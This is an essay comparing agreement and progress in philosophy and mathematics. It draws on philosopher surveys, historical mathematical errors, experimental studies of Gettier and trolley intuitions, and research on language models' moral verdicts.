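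The other reading of the history is that the questions that left philosophy were the ones suited to becoming mathematics or science. Suppose that only 40 of the 100 questions in 1600 could ever have done so. If 30 of them already have, only 10 of the remaining 70 can follow, or about 14%. Expecting 30% of today's questions to convert because 30% of the old ones did would be much too optimistic. This reading is compatible with Russell's point, which corrects an unfair judgement of philosophy's past, but it limits what we can infer about philosophy's future.

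People haven't been very good at telling in advance which philosophical questions can become mathematics. Galileo thought that comparisons of size didn't apply to infinity, and Gödel at first doubted that his own definition of calculation by rule covered everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel noted in 1946 that calculation was the first interesting concept of its kind to get a definition that doesn't depend on the choice of formal language. Provability and definability, which look very similar, had no such definition, so conversion was the exception even among concepts close to calculation. I would guess that some of today's philosophical questions will become mathematics, but that free will and the foundations of ethics are less likely to than calculation was, because people disagree about many more of the cases that a definition would have to fit.

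The same labelling could hide AI's successes. One of Dai's commenters compared philosophy with AI research, where people tend to stop calling something AI once it works. If a model found a definition that turned part of epistemology into mathematics, people might well count the result as a success in mathematics and go on saying that AI had never solved a philosophical problem.

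## Agreement among mathematicians and among philosophers

David Bourget and David Chalmers have twice surveyed philosophers to measure how much they disagree. In 2009 they put thirty multiple-choice questions to the members of 99 leading departments, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 931 people (about 47%) replied. In 2020 they invited 7,685 philosophers from around the world, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey.

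### What philosophers believe

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) warns against comparing the headline figures of the two surveys, because the second covered a much broader group. For a fair comparison, Bourget and Chalmers selected 100 departments similar to those surveyed in 2009. In these departments, 27% responded to the second survey. The table uses the figures from this comparison and counts only people who accept or lean towards a single answer.

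| Question | Leading answer | 2009 | 2020 | Chance that two philosophers agree, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External world | It exists and we can know about it | 82% | 83% | 83% |
| God | Atheism | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Free will | Compatible with determinism | 59% | 63% | 57% |
| Mind | Physical | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | 31% | 31% | 52% |
| Right action | Deontology | 26% | 23% | 34% |

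The last column, calculated from the survey's percentages, gives the chance that two randomly chosen philosophers picked the same answer, leaving out anyone who skipped the question, was undecided or gave some other reply. The question about right action offered deontology (which emphasises duties), consequentialism (which judges acts by their results) and virtue ethics (which starts from good character). People choosing among these three at random would agree 33% of the time, and philosophers agree 34% of the time. On Newcomb's problem, which has two options, philosophers agree barely more often than the 50% expected from random choice.

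Newcomb's problem is a special case because many philosophers have no view on it, whereas nearly everybody has thought about right action. In the full 2020 survey, 714 of 1,785 respondents skipped the question on Newcomb's problem or said they weren't familiar enough with it, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*.

Philosophers' opinions also change slowly. Support for the view that free will is compatible with determinism grew by 3.7 percentage points in eleven years, and at that rate it would take almost another century to reach 95%. The change might only reflect differences in who replied to each survey. Among people who answered both surveys, most shifts were under two points.

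If philosophers disagree mainly because many of them are answering questions outside their specialty, specialists should agree more. They do on Newcomb's problem, where 23% of decision theorists who chose a side would take one box, compared with 46% of other philosophers who chose a side. But logicians are more evenly divided than other philosophers about whether classical logic is correct, and epistemologists are more evenly divided about whether the standards for "knowing" something vary with context.

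The biggest gap is in the philosophy of religion, where 78% of the specialists who took a side believe in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Most people in each group agree with one another, but the two groups favor opposite answers. Believers may be more likely to take up the subject, or studying it may persuade people. Bourget and Chalmers say they can't distinguish these explanations using their data. If number theorists and other mathematicians were split this way over a theorem, someone would check the proof.

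### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, argues that philosophers have converged on true answers to the big questions of their field far less than scientists and mathematicians have. He counts a question as big if people in the field thought it was at the start of the period being studied. A list made today would understate progress, since people tend to drop questions once they have answered them.

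Chalmers's argument has two premises. Philosophers have converged less on answers to their big questions than scientists have on theirs, and if they have converged less on answers, they have converged less on true answers. Because the second premise compares the two fields, it would be false if scientists had mostly converged on falsehoods while philosophers had slowly converged on truths. Chalmers thinks this is implausible.

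Nobody surveyed philosophers in 1809, so Chalmers supports the first premise by comparing philosophy with mathematics. David Hilbert listed 23 problems for mathematicians in 1900, and by the time Chalmers wrote, they had clearly solved around ten and partly solved another seven. None of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy* had led to universal agreement, and almost none had come close. The gap has widened since then, because the Riemann Hypothesis was part of Hilbert's eighth problem.

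The comparison is somewhat unfair to philosophy. Hilbert wanted problems that were hard but not hopeless, while Russell was introducing beginners to questions that no one had managed to answer. A fairer comparison would use a list of questions that ambitious philosophers in 1912 expected to settle soon. That list would probably still have done much worse than Hilbert's, but perhaps better than Russell's.

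Chalmers's immediate explanation is that philosophers can nearly always deny a premise. Mathematicians and scientists reach surprising conclusions from axioms and observations that hardly anyone rejects. When a philosopher argues for a surprising conclusion, her opponents usually find a premise they can reject without giving up much else. They then defend a more sophisticated version of their old view, so everyone learns something from the argument but they still disagree.

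He considers seven deeper explanations and thinks that each may be partly right:

- Questions leave philosophy once people can answer them. But this doesn't explain why free will in particular is still there.
- There may be no objective truth to converge on. Chalmers has some sympathy with this about ethics, but not about philosophy as a whole.
- People may use the same words in different senses. Often a real disagreement remains after they have sorted the senses out.
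- Philosophical claims may be further from any data. So are many scientific claims about the distant past.
- The profession may reward disagreement more than the sciences do. It is hard to believe that this alone explains why scientists could sequence the human genome while philosophers are still stuck on how mind and body are related.
- Human minds may have some flaw that gets in the way of philosophy. One would have to say which flaw, and why it does less harm in science.
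- Humans did not evolve to do philosophy. They did not evolve to do abstract mathematics either.

What makes philosophical questions special remains, in Chalmers's view, an open question.

### Agreement about what fails

Many philosophers are more optimistic than this. In the 2020 survey, 42% said that philosophy had made a lot of progress, 47% said a little and only 4% said none. One reason for optimism is that philosophers often agree that a particular theory or argument fails, even when they disagree about what should replace it.

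Chalmers's examples include a result by David Lewis. It is tempting to think that the probability of "if A, then B" is just the probability of B given A. For a fair die, "if it lands even, it lands six" would then have a probability of 1/3. Suppose this rule always holds, including after someone learns more about how the die landed. If she learns that it landed six, the probability of six given even becomes 1, so the "if" sentence has probability 1. If she learns that it didn't land six, the sentence has probability 0. Her probability now must be the average of these, weighted by how likely each is:

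P(if even, then six) = 1 × P(six) + 0 × P(not six) = 1/6

But the rule gave 1/3, so it can't always hold. Lewis's argument is as decisive as an argument in philosophy gets, and a verifier could check it. It refuted one precise theory, but related theories survived. Some philosophers, for example, keep a version of the rule by denying that "if" sentences state facts that can be true or false.

Gettier's refutation of the view that knowledge is justified true belief, the most famous refutation in philosophy, is less widely accepted than its reputation suggests. In a 2020 survey, 24% of the philosophers who answered a question about the analysis of knowledge still accepted or leaned towards that view, as did 20% of the epistemologists who took a side. Some of them may have had in mind a repaired version of it, although the survey offered "other analysis" as a separate option. It would be surprising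 if a fifth of geometers thought that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron, since the formula fails for polyhedra shaped like picture frames.

Philosophers converge on negative results, but less completely than mathematicians do. AI's success in mathematics bears most directly on these results, because AI models for mathematics get constant practice at finding contradictions and counterexamples.

### How mathematicians come to agree

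Mathematicians usually agree about whether a proof works long before anyone writes it in Lean. The philosopher Jody Azzouni thinks they agree because an ordinary proof indicates a formal derivation, a chain of steps so small that a machine could check each one. On his view, mathematicians are all tracking the same derivation, even if nobody ever writes it out. They agreed about most of Euclid's proofs for two thousand years before anyone invented a formal system, so if Azzouni is right, they must have been following rules that nobody had fully stated.

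Jeremy Avigad, a logician and philosopher, has tried to explain how mathematicians can judge long proofs reliably when people are careless and a single bad step ruins a derivation. If a proof has 1,000 steps and a mathematician has an independent 99.9% chance of getting each one right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37%. Avigad argues that mathematicians break a proof into lemmas that they can understand separately, try each one on examples, and compare it with similar results. If a step turns out to be wrong, there is often another way to reach the same lemma, so one error need not ruin the proof. Thurston likewise thought that mathematicians rely more on careful thinking about ideas than on formal checking.

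Referees and later mathematicians then test the result. Referees read it, though not always line by line, and later mathematicians use it in their own proofs, where a false lemma is likely to cause trouble eventually. Philosophers also have referees and build on each other's work, but they can base a large literature on a mistaken premise about free will for decades without reaching a conclusion everyone recognises as wrong.

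### When mathematicians get it wrong

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. In the hardest case, a country with five neighbours, he freed a colour by swapping two colours along one chain of countries and another two along a second chain. Either swap works by itself. Mathematicians accepted the proof until 1890, when Percy Heawood published a map on which making both swaps gives two neighbours the same colour.

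Mathematicians can agree on a bad proof for a long time, as they did with Kempe's proof of the four color theorem. But the agreement ended when a single map exposed the error, and Kempe accepted the correction. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer, and Georges Gonthier later led the checking of a proof in the proof assistant Coq.

The Italian school of algebraic geometry went wrong more slowly. From the late nineteenth century, Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques, Francesco Severi and others relied heavily on geometric intuition and discovered a great deal about curved surfaces. As their arguments became looser, outsiders found it hard to tell which results had been proved, and some of the results were false. In 1946 Severi claimed that a surface defined by an equation of degree six could have at most 52 sharp points of a certain kind, but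 fifty years later Wolf Barth constructed one with 65.

The Italian algebraic geometers shared training and intuitions, and were confident about claims that they couldn't justify to anyone else. Critics say the same about schools of philosophy. But Oscar Zariski, André Weil and others rebuilt the Italians' subject on algebraic foundations, which let people sort their theorems into true, false and unproved. Many turned out to be true. Philosophers who distrust a school's intuitions have no comparable foundations on which to rebuild its work.

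The dispute about Shinichi Mochizuki's proof looks even more like a philosophical one. In 2012 he posted about 500 pages that claimed to prove the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of numbers satisfying a + b = c. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix visited him in Kyoto in 2018 and concluded that one crucial step had a serious gap. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory. His own institute's journal published the proof in 2021, but most number theorists outside his circle remained unconvinced. Each side thought the other had failed to grasp something basic, and further discussion didn't resolve the disagreement. But people on both sides can say what would vindicate Mochizuki, a formal proof of the conjecture that a verifier accepts, while nobody can name a comparable test for the dispute over free will.

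Mathematicians can also disagree about much easier proofs. Matthew Inglis and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument from undergraduate calculus was valid. It derived the integral of 1/x by taking the formula for the integral of xᵏ and letting k approach −1. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and those who called it valid usually kept that view after seeing an objection others had raised. This shows that mathematicians don't all share one standard for what a written proof may leave out, not that they disagree about the theorem, which is in every calculus textbook. Writing out the missing step would settle whether it holds, but not whether the author should have included it.

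The debate about speculative mathematics, in which Thurston defended his own work, was entirely about standards. Jaffe and Quinn started it in 1993 by arguing that mathematicians should label speculative work clearly and leave much of the credit for whoever later proved the results. They cited the Italian school as a warning. Many distinguished mathematicians replied, and they disagreed, much as philosophers do, about how much rigour mathematics needs and how much credit a brilliant guess deserves. These are philosophical questions about mathematics, and no proof could answer them.

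### Disagreement about axioms

The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane argues that people exaggerate the contrast between mathematics and philosophy by comparing mathematicians' theorems with philosophers' premises. Mathematicians agree about what follows from the usual axioms, but they and philosophers of mathematics disagree about whether the axioms are true, much as people disagree about moral principles. Some reject proofs that show a thing exists without constructing it. Others want to add axioms that would settle the continuum hypothesis but disagree about which ones to add.

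Philosophers were divided on these matters in the 2020 survey. Of those who answered, 38% thought that the continuum hypothesis has a definite truth value, 29% thought that it doesn't, and the rest gave some other reply. No account of the foundations of mathematics had more than 21% support.

Most mathematicians can carry on without settling questions such as whether the continuum hypothesis is true. A set theorist can explore what follows if it is true and what follows if it is false, and publish both. Philosophers can do the same, and they agree fairly well about conditional claims, such as the proven result that certain principles about populations can't all be true. The two professions would look more alike if we compared only their conditional claims.

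But in ethics people often need to know more than which conclusions follow from which assumptions. A hospital deciding whether to experiment on pigs gains little from learning that one theory permits the experiment and another forbids it. Clarke-Doane points out that it wouldn't help to declare both theories correct, each about its own kind of "ought", because the hospital would still have to decide which "ought" to act on. By contrast, a set theorist who is told that there are two equally good kinds of set can study both.

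### Truth, method or training signal

The surveys don't show that philosophical questions have no true answers for AI to find, because what experts agree on can change without the truth changing. In 1885 mathematicians agreed that Kempe had proved the four-colour theorem, and in 1895 they agreed that nobody had, but the theorem was true at both times.

Billon and Vellozzo, in *What is the Point of Persistent Disputes?*, examine a more careful version of this pessimism. They call a dispute persistent if it has lasted long enough for both sides to share their evidence and assess each other's arguments, without much new evidence coming in. Perhaps the best explanation of such a dispute is that the parties mean different things, are each right by their own standards, or are both wrong. Billon and Vellozzo reply with a long mathematical controversy about functions. Eighteenth-century mathematicians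 argued, for example, about whether the shape of a plucked string, with its sharp corner, counts as a function. Billon and Vellozzo think such disputes can be about the best way to understand a topic, and that people can settle them and learn something important. One example from mathematics shows that this is possible, but it is little evidence of how often it will happen in philosophy.

Another possibility, defended by Peter van Inwagen, is that the answers exist but humans aren't clever enough to find them. He argues that it would be a strange coincidence if the ability needed for philosophy were only just within human reach, and that if it were well within reach, people would have made more progress. Chalmers replies that humans already seem to be only just clever enough for a vast range of mathematics and science, so the coincidence isn't so strange. He adds that if van Inwagen is right,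 people might build artificial beings intelligent enough to answer the questions.

Chalmers observes that the ablest philosophers disagree about as much as everyone else. If lack of ability were what kept philosophers from agreeing, one would expect the ablest to agree more. Perhaps agreement requires so much more ability than any human has that the differences between philosophers don't matter, but the simpler explanation is that philosophers lack a method that would let ability lead to agreement. AI's success in mathematics shows that it can go beyond what people have managed to do by thinking, which would be encouraging if ability were the obstacle. AI might also discover the method that philosophers lack, but its theorems don't show that it can, because mathematicians already had a method.

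Philosophers' disagreement leaves developers without a training signal, whatever its cause. Suppose a developer trained a model to choose among the three theories of right action and rewarded it for matching a randomly chosen philosopher from the 100 comparable departments. Of the philosophers who picked a single theory, 36% chose deontology, 34% consequentialism and 29% virtue ethics, so the model would learn to favour deontology because of a lead of about two points. If the developer used the full 2020 survey instead, the model would learn to favour virtue ethics, so its moral theory would depend on which departments the developer had asked.

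Disagreement among philosophers would be a problem for a developer training a model even if some of them knew the right answer. Chalmers thinks an individual can know a philosophical truth that her peers reject, though the profession as a whole doesn't know it. A developer who counts votes couldn't identify her. Ratings of individual arguments may be better training data, and widely accepted refutations are better still. A model trained on refutations would get good at showing philosophers which of their theories fail, but they already agree most about that.

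## Intuitions in mathematics and in thought experiments

Many people think mathematicians and philosophers rely on intuitions differently. A mathematician's intuition suggests what to try to prove, and then a proof confirms it or a counterexample refutes it. A philosopher often has no further evidence against which to check an intuition about an imagined case. If this contrast is right, an AI with poor intuitions could still succeed in mathematics because proofs would correct them, but the same intuitions would mislead it in philosophy.

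### A curve with no tangents

It seems obvious that a curve you can draw without lifting the pen must have a tangent almost everywhere, that is, a straight line showing which way the curve is heading. There may be sharp corners, but between them the curve has to be heading somewhere. Most mathematicians in the early nineteenth century believed this, and some thought they had proved it. In 1872 Karl Weierstrass presented a continuous curve that has no tangent anywhere. One version of it is the sum of infinitely many waves:

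cos(πx) + ½ cos(13πx) + ¼ cos(13²πx) + ⅛ cos(13³πx) + …

Each wave is half as high as the one before. All the waves after the tenth combined can't move any point by more than 1/512, and this limit halves with each further wave, so the curve has no jumps. But each wave also goes up and down 13 times as often as the one before, which makes it 6.5 times as steep. At its steepest, it is steeper than all the earlier waves combined. However far you zoom in, new and steeper waves appear, and Weierstrass proved that the curve has no definite direction at any point.

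Charles Hermite wrote that he turned away in horror from continuous functions that have no tangents, but he didn't deny that they existed. Mathematicians had exact definitions of "continuous" and "tangent", so they had to accept that their intuition was wrong. AI can correct mathematicians in the same way. In May 2026, an OpenAI model found arrangements of points that beat the square grids mathematicians had thought best.

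Philosophers have no such proof about the woman who reads the right time from a stopped clock. If someone insists that she knows the time, nobody can refute him from agreed definitions, because the dispute is about how to define knowledge.

### Judgement in mathematics

Mathematicians can't prove their axioms, so they also have to rely on judgement. Kurt Gödel thought that people have something like a perception of sets, and that the axioms "force themselves upon us as being true".

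Some axioms that once seemed obvious were false. One was that for every condition, there is a set of all the things that meet it. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that aren't members of themselves. Such a set would be a member of itself if and only if it wasn't. This contradiction refuted the axiom as decisively as Weierstrass's curve refuted the belief about tangents.

When mathematical intuitions conflict, there is usually no contradiction to show which one is wrong. The axiom of choice says that, given any collection of non-empty sets, there is a way to pick one member from each, even without a rule for choosing. Most people find this obvious. But in 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used it to prove that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each as big as the original. Mathematicians therefore had to choose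 between an attractive principle and an intuition about a case, as philosophers do with the repugnant conclusion. Most kept the axiom. They needed it for many useful theorems, and they could explain the strange result by the fact that some of the pieces are too irregular to have a volume.

Gödel also thought that an axiom with enough good consequences could deserve acceptance even if it wasn't intuitive. Penelope Maddy, a philosopher who has studied how set theorists defend new axioms, gives such consequences more weight than intuition. Her account makes mathematics look more like philosophy, since philosophers seeking reflective equilibrium also judge principles partly by what they imply.

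A strong new axiom may imply something about whole numbers that mathematicians can confirm by calculation or prove from weaker axioms. When a moral principle implies something about a new case, philosophers usually have only another intuition to check it against. Mathematicians also need few intuitive judgements about axioms, because nearly all of their theorems follow from the same short list, while philosophers often need new premises for each question. Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses.

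### Argument in philosophy

The other half of the contrast, that philosophy rests on intuitions, may be wrong too. Several philosophers deny it. Timothy Williamson says that the evidence against the traditional analysis of knowledge is that the person in the thought experiment doesn't know, rather than the psychological fact that this seems so to philosophers. Herman Cappelen examined well-known thought experiments and argued that their inventors usually defend their verdicts with reasons.

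Max Deutsch makes the same point about Gettier, who argued that Smith lacks knowledge rather than just asserting it. Gettier pointed out that Smith's belief is true because of the coins in Smith's own pocket, while Smith bases it on the coins in Jones's.

But this supports Gettier's verdict only if we add a premise, such as that a person doesn't know something if what makes his belief true has nothing to do with why he holds it. Someone can ask for an argument for that premise too, and eventually the arguments run out. Deutsch replies, correctly, that this happens with every argument in any subject, but his reply doesn't show how reliably people judge the premises where the arguments stop. It also isn't clear that Gettier's reason did much to persuade philosophers. Kim and Yuan note in *No Cross-Cultural Differences in Gettier Car Case Intuition* that Williamson himself wrote that philosophers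 accepted the refutation almost overnight because they found the thought experiments "intrinsically compelling".

Mathematicians and philosophers both argue from premises they can't prove, and both have to trust their judgement about some of them. Psychologists and philosophers have run experiments to test how reliable philosophical judgements are.

### Who shares the Gettier intuition

In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich published a survey of students at Rutgers University. One question was about Bob, who believes that his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. Somebody has recently stolen the Buick, and Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it.

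Most philosophers would say that he only believes it, and 74% of the Western students agreed, compared with 43% of the East Asian students and 39% of the South Asian students. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich concluded that philosophers who appeal to "our" intuitions may be describing the habits of their own culture.

Other researchers then failed to find the difference. Seyedsayamdost (2015), in *On Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, collected data from four sources and found no significant differences between ethnic groups or between richer and poorer participants. Kim and Yuan stayed as close to the original study as they could, asking the same question in person at Yale, another university in the north-eastern United States. There, 85.4% of 82 East Asian students and 86.2% of 58 Caucasian students denied that Bob knows. East Asian students whose first language wasn't English answered nearly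 the same way as those who grew up speaking it.

Something about the original survey or the people in it was probably unusual, though it isn't clear what. Critics have blamed the small sample of 23 East Asian participants, but if 85% of such students deny knowledge, only about five in a million samples of that size would contain ten or fewer who do.

People also answer differently depending on how researchers ask. In *Gettier Across Cultures* (2015), Machery, Stich and colleagues asked people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan about a man named Paul, whose wife Mary hasn't come home. A hospital tells him that it has admitted a Mary Jones, and he rushes out. The patient is a different Mary Jones, but his wife happens to be in another hospital. The researchers first asked whether Paul knows that his wife is in hospital, and later asked people to choose between "he knows" and "he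 feels like he knows, but he doesn't actually know".

On the first question, only about a third of the Bengali speakers in India denied that the people in this case and a similar one had knowledge. On the second, most of them denied it, and they no longer differed from the other three groups. Machery and colleagues suggest that the usual Bengali word for "know" can also mean something closer to "believe". If so, the difference in answers to the first question came mostly from the word's meaning rather than from a cultural disagreement about knowledge.

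A larger study, Machery, Stich and colleagues' *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia* (2017), tested the hospital case on people in 24 places and 17 languages. On the question with the contrast, roughly 70% to 90% of participants in each place shared the philosophers' verdict, except in a group of only 21 Bedouins in Israel. On the plain question, fewer than half of participants in several places, including France and Italy, denied knowledge.

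The wording of the second question may nudge people towards denying knowledge, since one of the options explains Paul's mistake. The wording can't fully explain the denials, because participants in the four-country study denied knowledge much less often in an ordinary case, about a man looking at a red table in good light. Both studies also left out people who thought the beliefs weren't justified, which is a bigger limitation. This helped reduce the four-country study's sample from 521 participants to 245. The results therefore apply to people who already accept half of Gettier's description of the case.

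Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested 4,724 people in 19 regions with three cases. Participants were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in an ordinary case than in a matching Gettier case, so the intuition appeared again. But its strength varied with the story, and it was weakest in a case about a counterfeit object. Similarly, philosophers agree more about Smith than about Henry and the fake barns.

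In the 24-place study, more conscientious people were also less likely to share the intuition. If 80% of the least conscientious shared it, the results imply that only about 60% of the most conscientious would. People who did well on three short arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers were more likely to share it. If 70% of those who got none right shared it, the same calculation gives about 86% of those who got all three right. A defender of the intuition can welcome the puzzle result, because it suggests that careful thinkers agree with Gettier. It is much harder to say whether the conscientiousness result means that conscientious people are worse at recognising knowledge.

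These studies remove one strong reason to distrust the intuition about Gettier cases, but they don't show that it is true. Mathematicians of every nationality once agreed, wrongly, that continuous curves have tangents. Widespread agreement is better evidence about knowledge, since how people use the word "know" at least partly determines what it means. It is weaker evidence about whether God exists or what people owe to animals, because the answers probably don't depend on how anyone uses words.

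### Whether training makes judgements steadier

One response to surveys of ordinary people's intuitions is that philosophers are experts. Nobody would test a conjecture in geometry by polling students, so perhaps only the verdicts of trained philosophers count. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* suggests that this "expertise defense" may only have delayed the challenge, since researchers can run the same tests on philosophers.

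In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order in which people read moral cases affected philosophers about as much as it affected other people. For a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants read about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. In the Switch case, someone can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the Push case, someone can stop it by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. Instead of Push, some participants read a Drop case, in which a lever drops the victim onto the track. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

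People who read the Switch case first gave it an average rating of 3.2, compared with 4.2 among those who read it after Push or Drop. The effect was no smaller among philosophers and may have been larger among specialists. Of the professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave both of their cases the same rating when Switch came first, and 56% did so when it came second.

The order of the cases affected the judgements of philosophers who already knew the trolley problem, as this family of cases is called, as much as those of philosophers who didn't. The philosophers who knew it, 77% of the total, had presumably considered both kinds of case before. Reading the Push case first could in principle help someone notice a reason against diverting the boxcar that she had overlooked, but that probably doesn't explain why these philosophers' judgements shifted.

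The wording of a choice had an even bigger effect. Participants chose between a safe programme and a risky one for dealing with a disaster. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people without action. The safe programme saves 200, and the risky one has a 1 in 4 chance of saving all 800 and a 3 in 4 chance of saving none. Among philosophers, 32% chose the risky programme when the options were described by how many people would be saved, and 79% chose it when they were described by how many would die. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%.

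Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half the participants to think about each case from several angles, including other ways of describing it, and made them wait before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order and wording of the cases affected their answers just as much.

One earlier finding didn't hold up as well. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases also changed how many philosophers accepted the general principle that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect (62% in one order and 46% in the other). In the follow-up, the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference small enough to be chance, but too few people took part under the original conditions for a good comparison.

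The cases were also unusually hard, and some verdicts were much steadier than others. The average rating for pushing the hiker, for example, moved only from 5.5 to 5.2. The experiments give us good reason to put less weight on verdicts about cases like Switch, but little evidence about verdicts that hardly anyone doubts.

It isn't surprising that training helped so little, since nobody can check a philosopher's answer to the trolley problem, even after she has studied it for decades. A mathematician who guesses that a statement is true often finds out later whether she was right, so she can learn which of her hunches to trust. For example, after Weierstrass's counterexample, students learned not to assume that a continuous curve has tangents.

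### Language models' verdicts

Language models often give the same verdicts on famous cases as people do. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports that seven of eight models would throw the lever in the standard trolley problem, while one declined to choose. Their answers to the footbridge version, which resembles Push, also reflected the importance people attach to personal force and intention. In the Heinz dilemma, all eight answered that a man was justified in stealing a drug to save his wife.

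These cases appear many times in the models' training data, so agreement on them may reflect only that exposure. Changing the cases is a better test. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) first confirmed that four models rated 30 moral scenarios much as people did, then reworded each scenario slightly to change its meaning. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than wrongfully convicted ones, but the models rated the two campaigns about the same. Across the reworded scenarios, the models' ratings matched people's less closely.

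That study used older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably distinguish a rightful conviction from a wrongful one. The failure still shows that a model can match people's judgments on familiar cases without having learned what those judgments depend on.

A model can also change its verdict when the morally important facts stay the same. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) collected 31 responses from one small model to variants of the trolley problem. The model called rerouting the trolley by breaking a laser beam with one's hand "the right thing to do" and gave its confidence as 9. For another variant, it replied that there was no one right answer. The study was exploratory and an AI system helped classify the responses, so it is weak evidence about how often such changes happen.

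Thought experiments about knowledge require a model to keep track of what a person believes, what is true, and what the person knows. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tests a simpler version of this task, in which a user states a belief and the model has to acknowledge it even if it is false. Earlier research had found that models often fail to do this. The new study varied the wording across 18 verbs and told models that they must, might or must not check the facts. The models' success depended on the phrasing, just as people's answers in the Gettier studies changed with the form of the question.

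*Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) had models answer as members of particular groups, such as physicists or philosophers of science, and found that the answers were distributed much like those in real surveys. *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) compared simulated philosophers with the 2020 survey and found that the simulated answers varied too little, partly because the models gave specialists in the same field mostly the same views. Real specialists often disagree, as logicians do over classical logic.

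### Why a model's agreement adds little

Suppose someone thinks a verdict is as likely to be true as false, and then learns that most people accept it. If she thinks people are right about such cases 80% of the time, she should now be 80% confident that the verdict is true. Agreement from a second judge, equally reliable and independent of the first, would raise this to about 94%. But if a model would have repeated the popular verdict whether or not it was true, its agreement should leave her confidence at 80%.

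Today's models are much closer to the judge who repeats what people say. *Can Machines Philosophize?* acknowledges that a model's answers reflect the distribution of views in its training data. In an informal test, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, one model chose to divert the trolley and said that truth is correspondence with the facts. On both questions, and on others about time, vagueness and whether there could be people without consciousness, it picked the most popular answer among the philosophers surveyed. Those answers may be right, but a model that had only learned which views are popular would have given them too.

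Asking several models doesn't solve this if they learned from much the same text. Asking one model to think for longer doesn't solve it either. Bentham's Bulldog points out that reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more coherent, so a system that starts from the wrong intuitions could stay wrong. In mathematics, reasoning can also correct a wrong intuition. A model that had read only mathematics from before 1872 would probably share the old belief about tangents, but it could try to prove the belief and find a counterexample.

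A model might be more useful when it disagrees with people. *Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* explores research in which nobody expects a model's verdicts to predict human ones. An unusual verdict could draw attention to a feature of a case that people had overlooked. Someone would then need an argument or another intuition to judge whether that feature matters or the model has made a mistake.

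Developers could make a model's verdicts somewhat more independent by controlling its training data. For example, they could train a model only on text from before 1963, when Gettier published his paper, and then ask it whether Smith knows. If it answered no, it couldn't be repeating what philosophers have written about Gettier. Its use of the word "know" would still come from people, which would help anyone trying to understand the ordinary concept of knowledge. This method would help less in ethics, because if a model were trained on the writing of a society that accepted slavery, its verdicts might reflect that acceptance.

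## Whether the same people are good at both

If mathematics and philosophy draw on the same talent, people who are very good at one should often be very good at the other. Some historical figures excelled at both. René Descartes, who argued that mind and body are separate substances, also worked out how to describe curves with equations. Gottfried Leibniz helped to invent calculus. Bernard Bolzano proved that a continuous curve that goes from below zero to above it must cross zero, and he gave an early account of what makes one claim follow from others. Gottlob Frege taught mathematics at Jena while he invented modern logic and changed how philosophers think about meaning.

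Edmund Husserl founded phenomenology, the study of experience as it seems to the person having it, after taking a doctorate in mathematics and working as Weierstrass's assistant. Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead wrote *Principia Mathematica* together, and at 63 Whitehead became a professor of philosophy at Harvard. Frank Ramsey and Hilary Putnam also did important work in both subjects, and in their cases it is fairly easy to see where the mathematics helped.

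### Ramsey and Putnam

Ramsey died in 1930 at 26. His best-known theorem implies that any six people include either three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. To see why, pick one of the six, say Alice. She either knows at least three of the other five or is a stranger to at least three. Suppose she knows three. If any two of those know each other, they and Alice all know each other, and if no two do, the three are all strangers. The same argument works with the roles swapped if she is a stranger to three. Ramsey proved a far more general version while working on a special case of the decision problem.

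In philosophy, Ramsey showed how to measure the strength of a person's beliefs. Suppose Ann values a book at 0, a concert at 7 and a trip to the theatre at 10. If she would be equally happy with the concert for certain or with a gamble that gives her the theatre trip if it rains and the book if it doesn't, her degree of belief in rain is 0.7. Ann's values can't be observed directly, so Ramsey also showed how to work out both her values and her degrees of belief from her choices alone, provided that her choices are consistent.

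He then argued that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Someone who is 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't would pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it doesn't. She would spend $1.20 and get back $1 whether or not it rains, losing 20 cents.

Ramsey needed mathematical skill for all of this. But he also assumed that the strength of a belief lies in how it leads a person to act, and critics of his theory mostly attack that assumption rather than his derivations. Another of his influential ideas, that "it is true that Caesar was murdered" means no more than "Caesar was murdered", needed no mathematics.

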